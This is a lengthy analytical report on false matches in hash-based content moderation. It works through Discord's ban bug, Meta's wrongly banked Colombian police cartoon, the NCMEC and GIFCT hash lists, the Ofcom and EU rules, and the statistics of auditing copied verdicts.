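Discord publicly gave two different totals for the users banned by the bug. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, its chief technology officer, said that the bug had banned about 200 users over the weekend for grid-like images and about 8,000 more since May for "other benign images", or about 8,200 in total. The support team gave about 8,200 from May through the previous week, plus 200 over the weekend, or about 8,400 in total. One of them may have counted the 200 differently, or Vishnevskiy may have rounded.

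The statements also differ on what the pictures were. Vishnevskiy said grids caused only about 200 of the bans, or roughly 2%. The support thread doesn't mention grids. Dellinger and some other reporters attributed all of the roughly 8,000 bans to images such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Discord has not described the other harmless pictures or publicly explained why grids matched. In the title of a post, donn blamed a collision in a neural hash, but the company's thread mentions neither.

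Both statements said Discord had unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that a community note attached to the company's post on X disputed this. The article doesn't give the note's wording or evidence, so it is unclear how many people, if any, were still locked out.

The weekend that made the news was not unusually bad. It saw about 100 bans a day, while the 8,200 bans by the beginning of July average nearly 130 a day even if the bug started on 1 May. The weekend's bans seem to have drawn attention because the victims could see what their pictures had in common and compared notes in public. The earlier victims had posted a variety of pictures, and each may have assumed that the ban was a one-off mistake.

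The problem would not have been noticeable in the overall numbers either, because the bug affected about 1 in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users.

### Making sure that a reviewer's decision takes effect

Human review protects people only if the penalty depends on its result. Discord's account supports this about as strongly as one case can. The reviewers reached the right answer, but it made no difference to the users, so hiring more reviewers or training them better would not have helped. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that account. Even if the software had worked, innocent users would still have been unable to upload anything while they waited.

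A company can check for this fault by counting, every day, the accounts that a reviewer has cleared but that are still restricted. Excluding accounts cleared in the last few minutes, the count should be zero. If Discord's explanation is right, its count would have been rising since May.

The company can also test the whole process. An employee uploads a harmless picture whose hash is in a test bank, a reviewer clears it, and the employee confirms that the account can upload again. Repeating this after every software update would catch a broken link between the review tool and the account system. The company should also test removals, since a reviewer's decision to remove something can also fail to reach the account system.

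Temporary restrictions can expire by default. If the software lifts a restriction after, say, 24 hours unless a reviewer has confirmed the match, an innocent user whose case gets lost is restricted for only one day. But if the review queue is long, restrictions on guilty users would also expire before a reviewer reached their cases. The company can limit this risk by letting the account restriction expire but keeping the matched file hidden until someone has reviewed it.

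Reviewers also have to judge each match themselves instead of approving it by default. People who check the output of accurate software tend to start trusting it, a habit known as automation bias. Reviewers' overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they protect people from false matches. If 990 of every 1,000 matches are right, a reviewer who approves all of them is correct 99% of the time but catches none of the 10 false matches.

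A more useful measure of reviewers is how many false matches they catch. The company can mix known false matches into the queue without telling reviewers which they are. If a reviewer approves 20 out of 100, the review misses about a fifth of false matches. For suspensions, a second person can judge the item without seeing the first decision. If each person independently misses a fifth, both will miss 4% of false matches. In practice the figure would be higher, because pictures that fool one person are likely to fool another.

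### Requiring several matches before acting

A company can also wait until an account has several matches before acting. The best-known example is Apple's cancelled 2021 plan for scanning iCloud photographs. The iPhone would have computed each picture's NeuralHash, compared it with the bank and uploaded the result in an encrypted record along with the photograph. Each matching record would have contained one piece of a key, and Apple would have needed about 30 pieces from the same account to assemble the key and read any of the records.

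Once an account passed the limit and the second hash confirmed the matches, reviewers would have seen low-resolution versions of the matching pictures. If the pictures were abuse material, Apple would have closed the account and reported it to NCMEC. A single false match would have had no consequences, and nobody would have looked at the picture.

To see how much protection this gives, take a rate of 5 false matches per 100,000 photographs, which is what the celebrity-face test implies for PhotoDNA with a bank of 1 million. A library of 10,000 photographs will then have 0.5 false matches on average. The chance of having none is (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 61%, so there is a 39% chance of at least one. If matches are independent, the chance of at least k is very nearly

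P(at least k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

where λ is the average number, here 0.5.

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging one library | Libraries wrongly flagged out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 393,000 |
| 2 | 9% | 90,000 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 14,000 |
| 5 | 0.017% | 170 |
| 10 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.0002 |
| 30 | 2 in 10⁴² | effectively none |

Requiring 10 matches would be plenty for libraries of this size, but the extra margin matters for larger ones. At the same rate, a requirement of 30 keeps the chance below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 115,000 photographs. A library of 500,000 would average 25 false matches and have about an 18% chance of reaching 30. Unless the false-match rate is very low, a fixed number is therefore more likely to wrongly flag people who take a lot of pictures. Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, which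 is one-fiftieth of the rate used here.

The calculation also assumes that false matches are independent, which is not true of real photographs. Somebody who holds down the shutter button can end up with 30 nearly identical pictures, and if one of them falsely matches, the others may well match too. In the extreme case, all 30 match or none does, so the chance of 30 false matches from the burst is the same as the chance of one from a single photograph, 1 in 20,000. This is more than 10³⁷ times the figure in the table. If the whole library consisted of such bursts, the chance of wrongly flagging it would be 1.7%.

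Real bursts fall somewhere in between, since small movements change some of the fingerprints. But even a weak version of this effect can outweigh the theoretical odds, which are tiny only because the formula multiplies 30 probabilities as if they were unrelated.

Counting the different bank entries matched, instead of the matching uploads, removes most of the problem. Pictures from one burst will usually match the same banked image, so they count once. If the bank holds a series of similar images, a burst could still match several of them, so the software should also group the user's near-duplicates and count each group once. Counting this way also protects somebody who reposts a single wrongly banked picture 30 times.

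Waiting for several matches can miss a person with 29 different abuse images. The approach is unsuitable for deciding whether to remove a public post, because one copy can do serious harm. It works better for deciding whether to penalize an account. For example, a service might remove each confirmed item immediately but treat the number of different items as evidence of whether the user meant to share them.

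### What Ofcom's codes ask for

Murray (2026) explained to Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Ofcom's codes set out steps online services can take to meet their duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. Companies may protect users in other ways, but following the codes is the safest way to comply.

The rules on intimate images specify in detail what a match may trigger. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 18 May announced the decision to recommend hash matching, and the government put the draft before Parliament in June. The recommendation applies to large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, and to high-risk services that mainly host pornography, store and share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly British users. It covers only images that users share publicly.

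Ofcom asks for human or other review of the first item that matches an unverified hash. With perceptual hashing, it asks for this again whenever the company changes the configuration. A service that loosens its match threshold must therefore review the next match with each unverified hash, even if it reviewed an earlier one. This is sensible because the reliability of a match at a distance of 10 bits is little evidence that one at 40 bits is reliable.

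For other matches, the company may remove the item without further review if it has enough confidence in the system. Otherwise, it should treat the match only as a reason to suspect the item is illegal. In either case, human moderators should review an "appropriate proportion" of what the software finds. The proportion depends on how well the technology performs, how badly the abuse could hurt the people in the images or those who see them, and how much a wrong decision would affect the uploader. The last factor supports reviewing a larger share of matches that could lead to the uploader losing an account.

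The draft calls for an appropriate balance between precision, the share of matches that are right, and recall, the share of copies that the software finds. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy. When choosing the balance, the company must consider how common the abuse is on its service, how many matches are false and how well its other checks catch them. It must review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of its reasoning.

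This flexibility is useful because a threshold that works for one service may be wrong for another. But two companies with very different false-match rates could both comply, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had the higher rate. A separate power may eventually produce firmer standards. Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism or child sexual abuse content, but only after the government approves minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom sent its final advice on these standards in May. As of its July update, ministers still had to approve and publish them, and nobody had accredited any technology.

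Under the draft, the hashes in the bank should also represent a significant number of original items, and the company should update the bank regularly and protect it from tampering. Ofcom expects the database to be at least as good as StopNCII.org, the leading outside list of intimate-image hashes. If a company finds abuse that is missing from its databases, it should take reasonable steps to add the hash.

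The company should also take reasonable steps to remove a hash once it determines that the original was not abuse. Under the draft, a moderator who sees the original image, or an upload with the same cryptographic hash, can judge the stored hash directly. If a perceptual hash produced the match, seeing a harmless upload is enough only if the company reasonably believes the upload's hash is exactly the same as the stored one. Otherwise, a beach photograph that falsely matched a real abuse image could lead the company to delete a correct hash. Different images can have the same perceptual hash, so this test reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

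Ofcom's *Statement* of 16 November 2026 contains the wider hash-matching duties and user bans mentioned earlier. It also recommends sanctions against British users who share other illegal content. These measures still have to pass through Parliament.

Together, the new measures give companies more matches to handle and more serious penalties to attach to them. The terrorism measure needs particular care, because if a misapplied verdict also counts towards a sanction, a journalist could lose an account as well as a post.

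### What the EU's Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, allows software to make the first decision alone and protects users mostly afterwards. A hosting company that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account must normally give the user a statement of reasons. In it, the company must disclose whether software detected the content or took part in the decision, and explain how the user can challenge the decision.

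Online platforms must also run a free complaints system that users can access for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform may not fully automate those decisions. If a complaint shows that the original decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its rulings are not binding.

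Small companies are generally exempt from the complaints rules. So are ordinary cloud storage services, because they don't spread files to the public, although they must still give reasons. A person who loses years of family photographs from cloud storage over a false match may therefore have a weaker right to a human decision than someone who loses a post on a public platform.

The Act is more specific about suspensions. Platforms must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. They must judge each case individually, on factors including the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person posted, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intent. Considering the share helps with large photo libraries, since 30 matches mean less among 500,000 pictures than among 100. Platforms may set stricter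 rules for serious crimes such as child sexual abuse, so they can still close an account over a single confirmed image.

The Act also requires a hosting company to inform the police or courts promptly if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening somebody's life or safety. The Act does not say that a person must first look at a matched file, so the company has to decide whether an unreviewed match is enough for suspicion.

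The complaints rules would have let Discord's European users challenge their bans, and the duty to reverse a wrong decision covers the step that failed. But that duty applies only after a user complains, and Discord's reviewers had already cleared people who may not have complained. A right to a human answer also does not help a user who assumes an appeal is pointless. Complaints can reveal errors in the bank, as the next section explains, but a company should not need one to carry out a decision its own staff have already made.

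## Keeping wrong verdicts out of the bank and taking them out

A successful appeal restores one post, but if the bank entry behind the removal is wrong, the software will keep removing other copies until somebody corrects the entry. In the Colombian police cartoon case, more than 200 people won their appeals before anybody corrected the bank.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment on another user's post. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police but showed three officers beating and kicking someone on the ground. Its text included "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

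A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to Meta's bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon in a comment, the software matched it to the bank and removed it. Only three people had viewed the comment, and nobody had reported it.

The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong. According to the Oversight Board, people appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of them, but the cartoon stayed in the bank.

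Meta had an alert for this situation. The removals and successful appeals triggered it around the time Meta removed the user's comment, and the alert went to an engineering team. When the Board raised the case a month later, Meta had still not reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for that review.

Meta restored the comment and reversed all the remaining removals only after the Board took the case. It also reversed the resulting strikes (penalty points against an account) and limits on what users could do.

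The user's failed appeal may have helped everyone else who posted the cartoon. If Meta had decided that appeal correctly, as it did nearly all the others, the user would have had no reason to go to the Board, and the cartoon might have stayed in the bank much longer.

The public still does not know how many copies Meta removed. Meta verified the number but barred the Board from publishing it, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems. The 215 appeals would mean 2,150 removals if 10% of the affected people appealed, or 10,750 if 2% did.

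### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers were supposed to agree before any image entered this bank. But Meta also told the Board that "a human reviewer" had entered the cartoon by mistake. The Board did not say in its ruling whether a second reviewer made the same mistake or the check failed in some other way.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of the harmless images they consider for the bank. With one reviewer, 500 of 10,000 harmless images get in. If two reviewers must agree and their mistakes are independent, the rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 25 images. But if the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the rate is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or 250 images, which is only half as many errors as with one reviewer.

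Reviewers often get an item wrong for the same reasons. They work from the same guidance, and two reviewers may both know too little about Colombia to recognise a parody of the police crest.

The appeals roughly show how hard this image was to judge. Meta got 5 of the 215 wrong, or 2.3%. Two independent reviewers with that error rate would both be wrong about once in 1,850 times, so a company that considers a million such images should expect more than 500 of these errors. The appeal reviewers may also have had an easier job, since they were judging ordinary people's posts, not a picture a colleague had proposed for a bank of criminal material.

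Requiring a second reviewer also keeps some correct entries out. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of harmful images by mistake, requiring both to approve excludes 9.75% of them. Sending disagreements to a third person would recover many of these.

The company can make the second opinion more independent by hiding the first decision and choosing a reviewer with different knowledge, such as a Spanish speaker who follows Colombian politics. It can also do a trial run before activating an entry, in which the software finds existing posts that match and a reviewer checks a sample of them. A trial run of the cartoon would probably have found people criticising the police, a strong hint that the image did not belong in a bank for criminal organisations.

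### The appeals circuit breaker

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes several remedies. The most promising is an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, provided the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is also high enough. Someone then reviews the banked item again and removes it if it is harmless. Some teams already used the circuit breaker, and Meta expected more to adopt it.

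Meta has not published the settings, but an invented example shows how such a breaker behaves. If it trips after k successful appeals, the average number of removals needed to produce them is

removals ≈ k / (a × w)

where a is the share of affected people who appeal and w is the share of appeals that succeed. If 2% of people appeal, 98% of them win and the breaker trips at five wins, about 5 / (0.02 × 0.98) = 255 removals come first. Because the number of appeals varies by chance, the actual figure could easily be anywhere between 80 and 520.

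| People who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Average removals before the fifth win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 51 |
| 2% | 98% | 255 |
| 2% | 9.8% | 2,551 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 5,102 |

These figures don't include the time an appeal takes. If the software removes 1,000 copies a day and each appeal takes three days from removal to decision, it will remove another 3,000 copies before the breaker trips.

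Delay matters even more when the software searches old posts, as it seems to have done with the 16-month-old cartoon. Such a search could remove every existing copy before the first person appeals, so the breaker would protect only future posts. A company can avoid this by searching in stages, for example acting on 100 old posts and waiting a week before continuing.

The breaker can also trip on a correct entry, for example if many newspapers use a banned propaganda video in their reports and win their appeals. The company should then keep the entry but have a person review its matches.

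Meta was also working on a tool to distinguish technical mistakes, such as false matches, from human ones, such as banking the wrong image. This is useful because deleting an entry from the bank is usually the right fix only for human mistakes.

### Ignore banks and time limits

Removing the cartoon from the bank would not stop another reviewer from adding it again. Meta therefore moves wrongly banked items to an "ignore" bank, and its software takes no action on posts that match them. This also saves reviewers from repeatedly judging the same harmless picture.

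An ignore bank can spread mistakes too. If somebody adds a death threat to the cartoon, the new version may still match the harmless one and escape removal. Ignore banks should therefore use a tight match threshold, and a match should not prevent reviewers from looking at a post that users have reported.

Meta said that for some of its established banks, its teams extract heavily appealed items within 48 hours so that someone can consider them for review and removal. This is much faster than the month that the cartoon's alert went unanswered. But the 48 hours seem to cover only finding and extracting the item, and Meta gave no deadline for the final decision.

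### When few people appeal

All these remedies work poorly if people do not appeal. Some may not notice that an old comment has disappeared, or may no longer use the service. Others, whom the company has accused of sharing terrorist or child abuse material, may be afraid to draw more attention to their accounts.

Wrong entries for obscure images can escape the breaker even when people appeal at the usual rate. Suppose a wrong entry matches only 40 posts. At the rates in the example, it will produce fewer than one successful appeal on average and almost never reach five. A hundred such entries could cause 4,000 wrongful removals without tripping the breaker.

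The company therefore needs to recheck entries without waiting for appeals. It could have someone recheck an entry after its first 10 matches, and again after 100 and 1,000. Random checks, which the next section covers, would find some of the wrong verdicts that these rechecks miss.

### When software decides the appeals

The breaker also needs people to decide the appeals. If software handles an appeal by checking the match again, it will find that the cartoon still matches the bank and reject the appeal, even if the original verdict was wrong.

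Closing appeals unread has much the same effect. If software closes 90% of appeals and reviewers approve 98% of the rest, the share of appeals that succeed falls to 9.8%, as in the third row of the table. The breaker then needs about 2,551 removals to trip, instead of 255. If it counts the unread appeals as failures, it may never trip, because the ratio of successes to failures will look too low. Unread appeals should not count as evidence that an entry is right.

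Meta does close some appeals without reviewing them. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an AI-generated image of an Indian woman to Instagram as pornography. Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then did the same with the user's appeal. The error in this case was leaving an image up, but an appeal against a removal can't correct a bank either if nobody reads it. After the Oversight Board took the case, Meta removed the image and added it to a bank.

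In an earlier case about a cartoon of Iran's supreme leader, the Board had asked Meta to change how it ranks appeals and decides which to close unread. It wanted the system to consider how sensitive the topic was and how likely the removal was to be wrong. Meta's report on the second half of 2024 lists this recommendation as complete, although the company committed to only part of it.

Complaints about automated appeals continued in 2026, when the Board ruled on a permanent account ban. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes a complaint that appeals lacked human oversight, even those from owners of long-standing and widely followed accounts. The Board upheld the ban but found that Meta did not give banned users "meaningful assistance". It recommended that Meta let them explain themselves in writing and show them what part AI had played in moderating their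 posts. If a wrong bank entry caused a wave of bans, an appeals system like the one described in the complaint would be slow to reveal it, though nobody has shown that hash matching caused the bans people were complaining about.

### What Meta has changed since 2023

The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked items when many people appeal and win. It would consider this done once Meta told the Board what rates would trigger a recheck and confirmed publicly that the process was running for every bank of violating content.

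Meta (2023) declared the recommendation complete in November of that year. It had set up a working group to advise the teams that run banks and to standardise their guidelines. But the announcement did not confirm that every bank had the process, and it referred to reassessing items only "where applicable". The Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* was more cautious, describing Meta as refining this part of its system.

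The Board had also asked for a limit on the time between flagging a banked item for review and removing it. Meta postponed this work to 2024. In its report on the second half of that year, Meta announced a system that flags a banked item when it matches a large volume of harmless content. The system then suspends all action on the item until somebody reviews it, which Meta expects to happen within 36 hours. If the item is harmless, Meta removes it from the bank.

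The hold is probably a bigger improvement than the deadline, because posts now stay up if nobody answers an alert. When the engineers did not act on the cartoon alert, the software kept removing posts. Leaving posts up is the safer default for political cartoons, but for child sexual abuse material it would be better to hide matches until a reviewer checks them.

Meta did not explain how the software identifies harmless matches before anyone has reviewed them. It may rely on successful appeals, as the older alerts did, in which case it has the same weaknesses. Meta also gave no figures on how often its teams meet the 36-hour target, and was still working on guidance for restoring posts removed because of a wrong entry.

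### Why Meta won't publish error rates

Meta rejected the Board's third recommendation, to publish how often it wrongly banks items, broken down by policy. Its main reasons were that figures for individual banks could confuse people without enough context, and that matching is only one part of a larger system, so a later step may correct an earlier error.

The second reason is fair for a bank that only sends matches to reviewers, but much weaker for one that removes posts automatically. In the cartoon case, the later step was the appeals process, which reversed 210 removals and left the rest in place. Meta could account for later corrections by publishing how many wrongful removals were still in force after, say, 30 days.

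The worry about context does not justify withholding all figures either. The Board asked for figures by policy, which would in some cases combine several banks, and Meta could explain what each figure leaves out. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the circuit breaker and the 36-hour target have reduced the number of errors.

At the end of 2024, Meta was preparing to give the Board a confidential overview of how accurately it enforced various policies. The overview could help the Board, but users and researchers would still not see the results.

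### The audit of NCMEC's hash list

A wrong entry in a shared bank can affect users of many companies, so outside checks are especially valuable there. In 2023, NCMEC commissioned what it describes as the first independent audit of a list of child abuse hashes. It chose Concentrix, which moderates content for other businesses, through a competitive process. According to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*, Concentrix did the work for free.

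Concentrix (2024) checked every item on the list, which then contained 325,885 videos and 213,037 images. Nine moderators worked at an NCMEC site from 16 October to 8 December 2023, and two of them independently reviewed each item against the definition of child pornography in US federal law. They found 59 exceptions among the 538,922 items, or about 1 in 9,100:

| Reason for the exception | Items |
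|---|---|
| Did not meet the legal definition | 50 |
| Sexually exploitative cartoon or anime that did not meet the definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
| Moderators could not tell whether the person was a child | 2 |

NCMEC removed all 59 from the list in less than five business days.

This is strong evidence that the list was very accurate, but the auditors probably missed some errors. Nine people reviewed each item twice over 40 weekdays, which makes nearly 1.08 million reviews, or about 3,000 per person per day. The moderators spent 40% to 65% of their working time reviewing, so if they worked eight-hour days, they had roughly four to six seconds per review, and 60% of the items were videos. That is enough time to recognise most abuse, but may not be enough to notice that a person in a video is an adult.

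The reviewers also had to agree or disagree with NCMEC's judgment. That judgment was right thousands of times for every time it was wrong, so the reviewers may have got into the habit of agreeing.

Concentrix could have helped outsiders estimate the missed errors by publishing how often its two reviewers flagged the same item. Suppose the first reviews flagged 50 of the 59 exceptions, the second flagged 45, and both flagged the same 36. If the reviews were independent, the estimated total would be 50 × 45 / 36, or about 63 errors, so the audit would have missed about four. But if each set of reviews flagged 32, with only five in common, the estimate would be 32 × 32 / 5, or about 205, and the audit would have missed most of the errors. Even then, fewer than 1 in 2,600 items would have been wrong.

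The audit measured the accuracy of entries, so it does not show how many people the 59 exceptions affected. It covers only the list as it stood in 2023, and NCMEC has added to it since. It also does not cover the other lists that NCMEC hosts. Hotlines and companies use those lists to share hashes of suspected abuse material, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*.

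### What gets into GIFCT's database

Classifying terrorist material requires more judgment than classifying child abuse imagery, and GIFCT's database has had no comparable audit of every item. The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing about 329,000 distinct images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

The entry rules originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT has since added material that attackers produce themselves, such as live streams of killings, as well as manifestos and branded propaganda. For material from a new attack, GIFCT's board must first formally decide to activate hash sharing.

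For other material, a single company can decide that an item meets the rules and add a hash with a label. About 92% of the hashes have a label for the type of behaviour, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. It can be hard to judge whether a picture glorifies an attack or merely shows it, so a second company's opinion would be most useful for these items.

Each GIFCT member decides which hashes to use and what to do with a match, so adding a hash does not automatically remove anything from another member's site. In GIFCT's illustration, the second company sends the match to a human reviewer. This is a good safeguard, but it is optional. A member that removes matches automatically relies on another company's reviewer, who may have applied different policies.

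### Correcting a shared entry

GIFCT members can comment on one another's hashes, and everyone with access to the database can see the comments. GIFCT (2022) describes a case in which one company questioned two hashes that another member had added for a music video. That member looked again, found that the video was not violent, graphic or explicit, and removed the hashes.

Members rarely use this feature. In 2022, only 1.63% of hashes had comments from a second reviewer, and by the end of 2025 about 2% did. In 6% of the cases with comments in 2022, a member thought the item did not meet the rules. GIFCT notes that this is about 0.1% of the whole database, but that is the error rate only if every hash without a comment is correct. The 6% is not a reliable estimate for the whole database either, because members do not choose at random which hashes to comment on.

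GIFCT also asked several members to check random samples of the hashes they had added. The members reported no significant problems and only a very small number of items that broke the rules. GIFCT did not publish the numbers, and the companies were checking their own work. An outside research group has since helped produce recommendations on accuracy and transparency, which GIFCT planned to implement during 2025, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

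Some disputes cannot be settled because nobody still has the original item. GIFCT stores only hashes, and members delete removed content after a time to comply with privacy laws. The hash generally stays in the database, so the copied verdict can remain after the evidence for it is gone. In the 2022 review, a member removed such hashes as a precaution. This is sensible for disputed entries, but removing every old hash would also let known propaganda back in.

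Even a clear correction may not remove every relevant hash. The database has about six hashes for each distinct item, because members add slightly different copies. Material from a single 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for nearly 120,000 hashes. If a company withdraws one hash of a harmless video, the others can still match it, and some may belong to other members. Whoever makes the correction has to find all of the video's hashes.

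The correction then has to reach every company that uses the database. When a member removes a hash, the others see the change when they next access the database. That may be within minutes for a company that checks often, but a company that downloaded the list months ago and never checked again won't see it. The correction may also not reach companies that have copied the item into their own banks.

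Outsiders can't easily trace these connections. In its comment on the cartoon case, the Center for Democracy & Technology thought Meta's bank was probably internal, but could not tell whether it also included GIFCT's hashes. A shared bank should record which companies have downloaded each entry and ask them to confirm when they have deleted it.

### Undoing the copied verdicts

Correcting the bank prevents new errors but does not undo earlier ones. Suppose a wrong entry has removed 10,000 posts. If users appeal 2% of the removals and win 98% of those appeals, 196 posts will be restored. The company has to find and restore the other 9,804 itself, as Meta eventually did with the cartoon.

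To undo the effects of a wrong verdict, a platform needs a record of which bank entry caused each action and what penalties followed. It should disable the entry before restoring any content, because software that searches existing posts might otherwise remove that content again.

| What the wrong entry caused | Repair | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | Restore them, whether or not anyone appealed | The company has deleted the files |
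| Labels or reduced distribution | Remove them and tell the user | The post has already lost its audience |
| Strikes | Cancel them and recalculate later penalties | No record links the strike to the entry |
| Suspended accounts | Reopen them and check that the owner can log in | The account's data has gone |
| New bank entries made from matching copies | Review them as well | Other companies have copied them |
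| Reports to NCMEC or the police | Send a correction for each report | The police may already have acted |

Strikes need particular care because penalties build on one another. Suppose a service suspends accounts at five strikes, and a user has five, including two for the cartoon. Cancelling those two leaves three, but the account will stay suspended unless the company also reconsiders the suspension. As the Discord bans showed, the company should then check that the account has reopened.

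Restoring all the removed posts at once is appropriate if the original verdict was wrong, although a few may break another rule, for instance because the user added a threat in the caption. If the verdict was misapplied, the company should not restore everything, since most of the removed posts may be genuine propaganda. Reviewers would have to pick out the news reports. If there was a false match, the company should restore only the posts that show the innocent picture.

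With a shared bank, each company has to do this work separately. GIFCT does not hold users' data, so it cannot restore posts for its members. Similarly, NCMEC could delete the 59 exceptions from its list, but only the companies could restore any files or accounts they had wrongly removed because of them. Concentrix's letter does not cover whether they did.

Reports to the authorities are the hardest to repair. The company should identify each report that relied on the wrong entry and ask NCMEC to forward a correction to every police force that received it. The company should do this without waiting for the user to complain, because a person under investigation may not know that there was a report or which picture caused it.

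## Auditing copied verdicts and bounding their error rate

An auditor estimates how many copied verdicts are wrong by checking a sample of them. The result depends heavily on whether the auditor counts bank entries or decisions, because a bank with very few wrong entries can still cause many wrong decisions.

### What to count

Suppose two companies each have a bank of 10,000 entries, and each bank produced a million matches last year. The first bank has 100 wrong entries for obscure pictures, and each matched 10 posts. The second has one wrong entry, for a popular meme that matched 50,000 posts.

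| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 100 (1%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 (0.1% of matches) | 50,000 (5% of matches) |
| People affected | 900 | 40,000 |
| Average time until correction | 200 days | 2 days |

The second company has the more accurate bank, but it made 50 times as many wrong decisions. The first company took much longer to correct its errors, because hardly anybody complained about the obscure pictures. Multiplying people by days gives 180,000 person-days under a wrong verdict at the first company and 80,000 at the second, so the first company did more harm by that measure.

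Published figures can diverge in the same way. Concentrix's audit of NCMEC's list counted only wrong entries. Google's figures in the European Commission's report cover both decisions and accounts. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of flagged items that reviewers rejected roughly halved, but the number of accounts Google reinstated after appeals rose from 10 to 19. Some of those suspensions may have been unrelated to hash matching. The same report lists LinkedIn's error rate as 0%, calculated as the number of account restrictions it reversed divided by the number of appeals. Both numbers were zero, so the rate was undefined.

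### Why appeals are a biased sample

Suppose a company wrongly removes 1,000 political cartoons and 1,000 family photographs that it mistook for abuse material. If 10% of the cartoonists appeal but only 1% of the accused parents do, the company will learn of 100 wrongly removed cartoons and 10 wrongly removed photographs. It will probably conclude that cartoons are the main problem, although it made both mistakes equally often.

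Appeals by uploaders also miss errors that leave harmful posts up, since uploaders don't complain when their own posts are left alone. Some wrong removals are found without a complaint. Microsoft reported no user complaints for 2023 or 2024 but reversed decisions connected with 34 items, which a count of successful appeals would have left out.

A high success rate among appeals helps auditors find a particular bad entry, as with the Colombian cartoon, but it doesn't show how many other entries are bad. To estimate that number, they need a random sample that includes decisions nobody has challenged.

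### What 300 clean checks prove

If a share p of copied verdicts is wrong, the chance that n independent checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 independent checks can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 0.99%. The 3/n rule used earlier approximates this bound.

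Copied verdicts are often not independent. Suppose the verdicts on the 300 items were copied from only 30 originals, 10 from each, and that the copies of each original are either all right or all wrong. After checking one copy, the auditor learns nothing from the other nine. The sample then contains only 30 independent checks, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because false matches and misapplied verdicts can affect some copies of an item and not others. A standard approximation for the number of independent checks is

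n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of copies checked per original and ρ is the correlation between copies, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If ρ is 0.71, the 300 items count as about 41 independent checks, and the bound is about 7%.

A correlation of 0.71 is realistic for some data. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, found it among frames from the same Japanese news broadcast when they measured the share of frames showing the prime minister. They repeatedly estimated this share from samples. When they used a method that treated frames as independent, its "95%" confidence intervals contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. When they allowed for the correlation, the intervals contained it 93% to 95% of the time in nearly all settings.

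### When the audit finds errors

When a sample contains errors, auditors usually use the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the auditor finds k errors in n checks, the upper limit is the error rate at which the chance of finding k or fewer would be 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of finding k or more would be 2.5%. The interval uses exact binomial probabilities, so it works for small samples and rare errors, though it is often a little wider than necessary.

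In the example with 30 originals, suppose one original and all 10 of its copies are wrong. An auditor who treats these as 10 errors in 300 checks gets an interval of 1.6% to 6.0%. Counting them correctly as one error in 30 gives the same estimate, 3.3%, but an interval of 0.08% to 17%.

Kazempourradi and colleagues counted this way when they tested detectors for invisible watermarks. Their 138 audio recordings were versions of 46 clips, so they based their intervals on 46. They calculated that a test with no errors would need 3,688 independent sources to show an error rate below 0.1%. The formula above gives about 3,000 because it allows a 5% chance that the true rate is above the upper limit, whereas a two-sided interval allows only 2.5%.

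### Sampling by original verdict

An auditor can avoid the problem of repeated copies by drawing original verdicts at random and weighting each by its number of copies. The estimated share of wrong copied verdicts is

(c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₙeₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where c is the number of copies of an original and e is 1 if the original is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose an auditor checks 300 originals with 60,000 copies between them and finds one mistake, on an item with 3,000 copies. Only 0.3% of the originals are wrong, but the estimate for copied verdicts is 5%.

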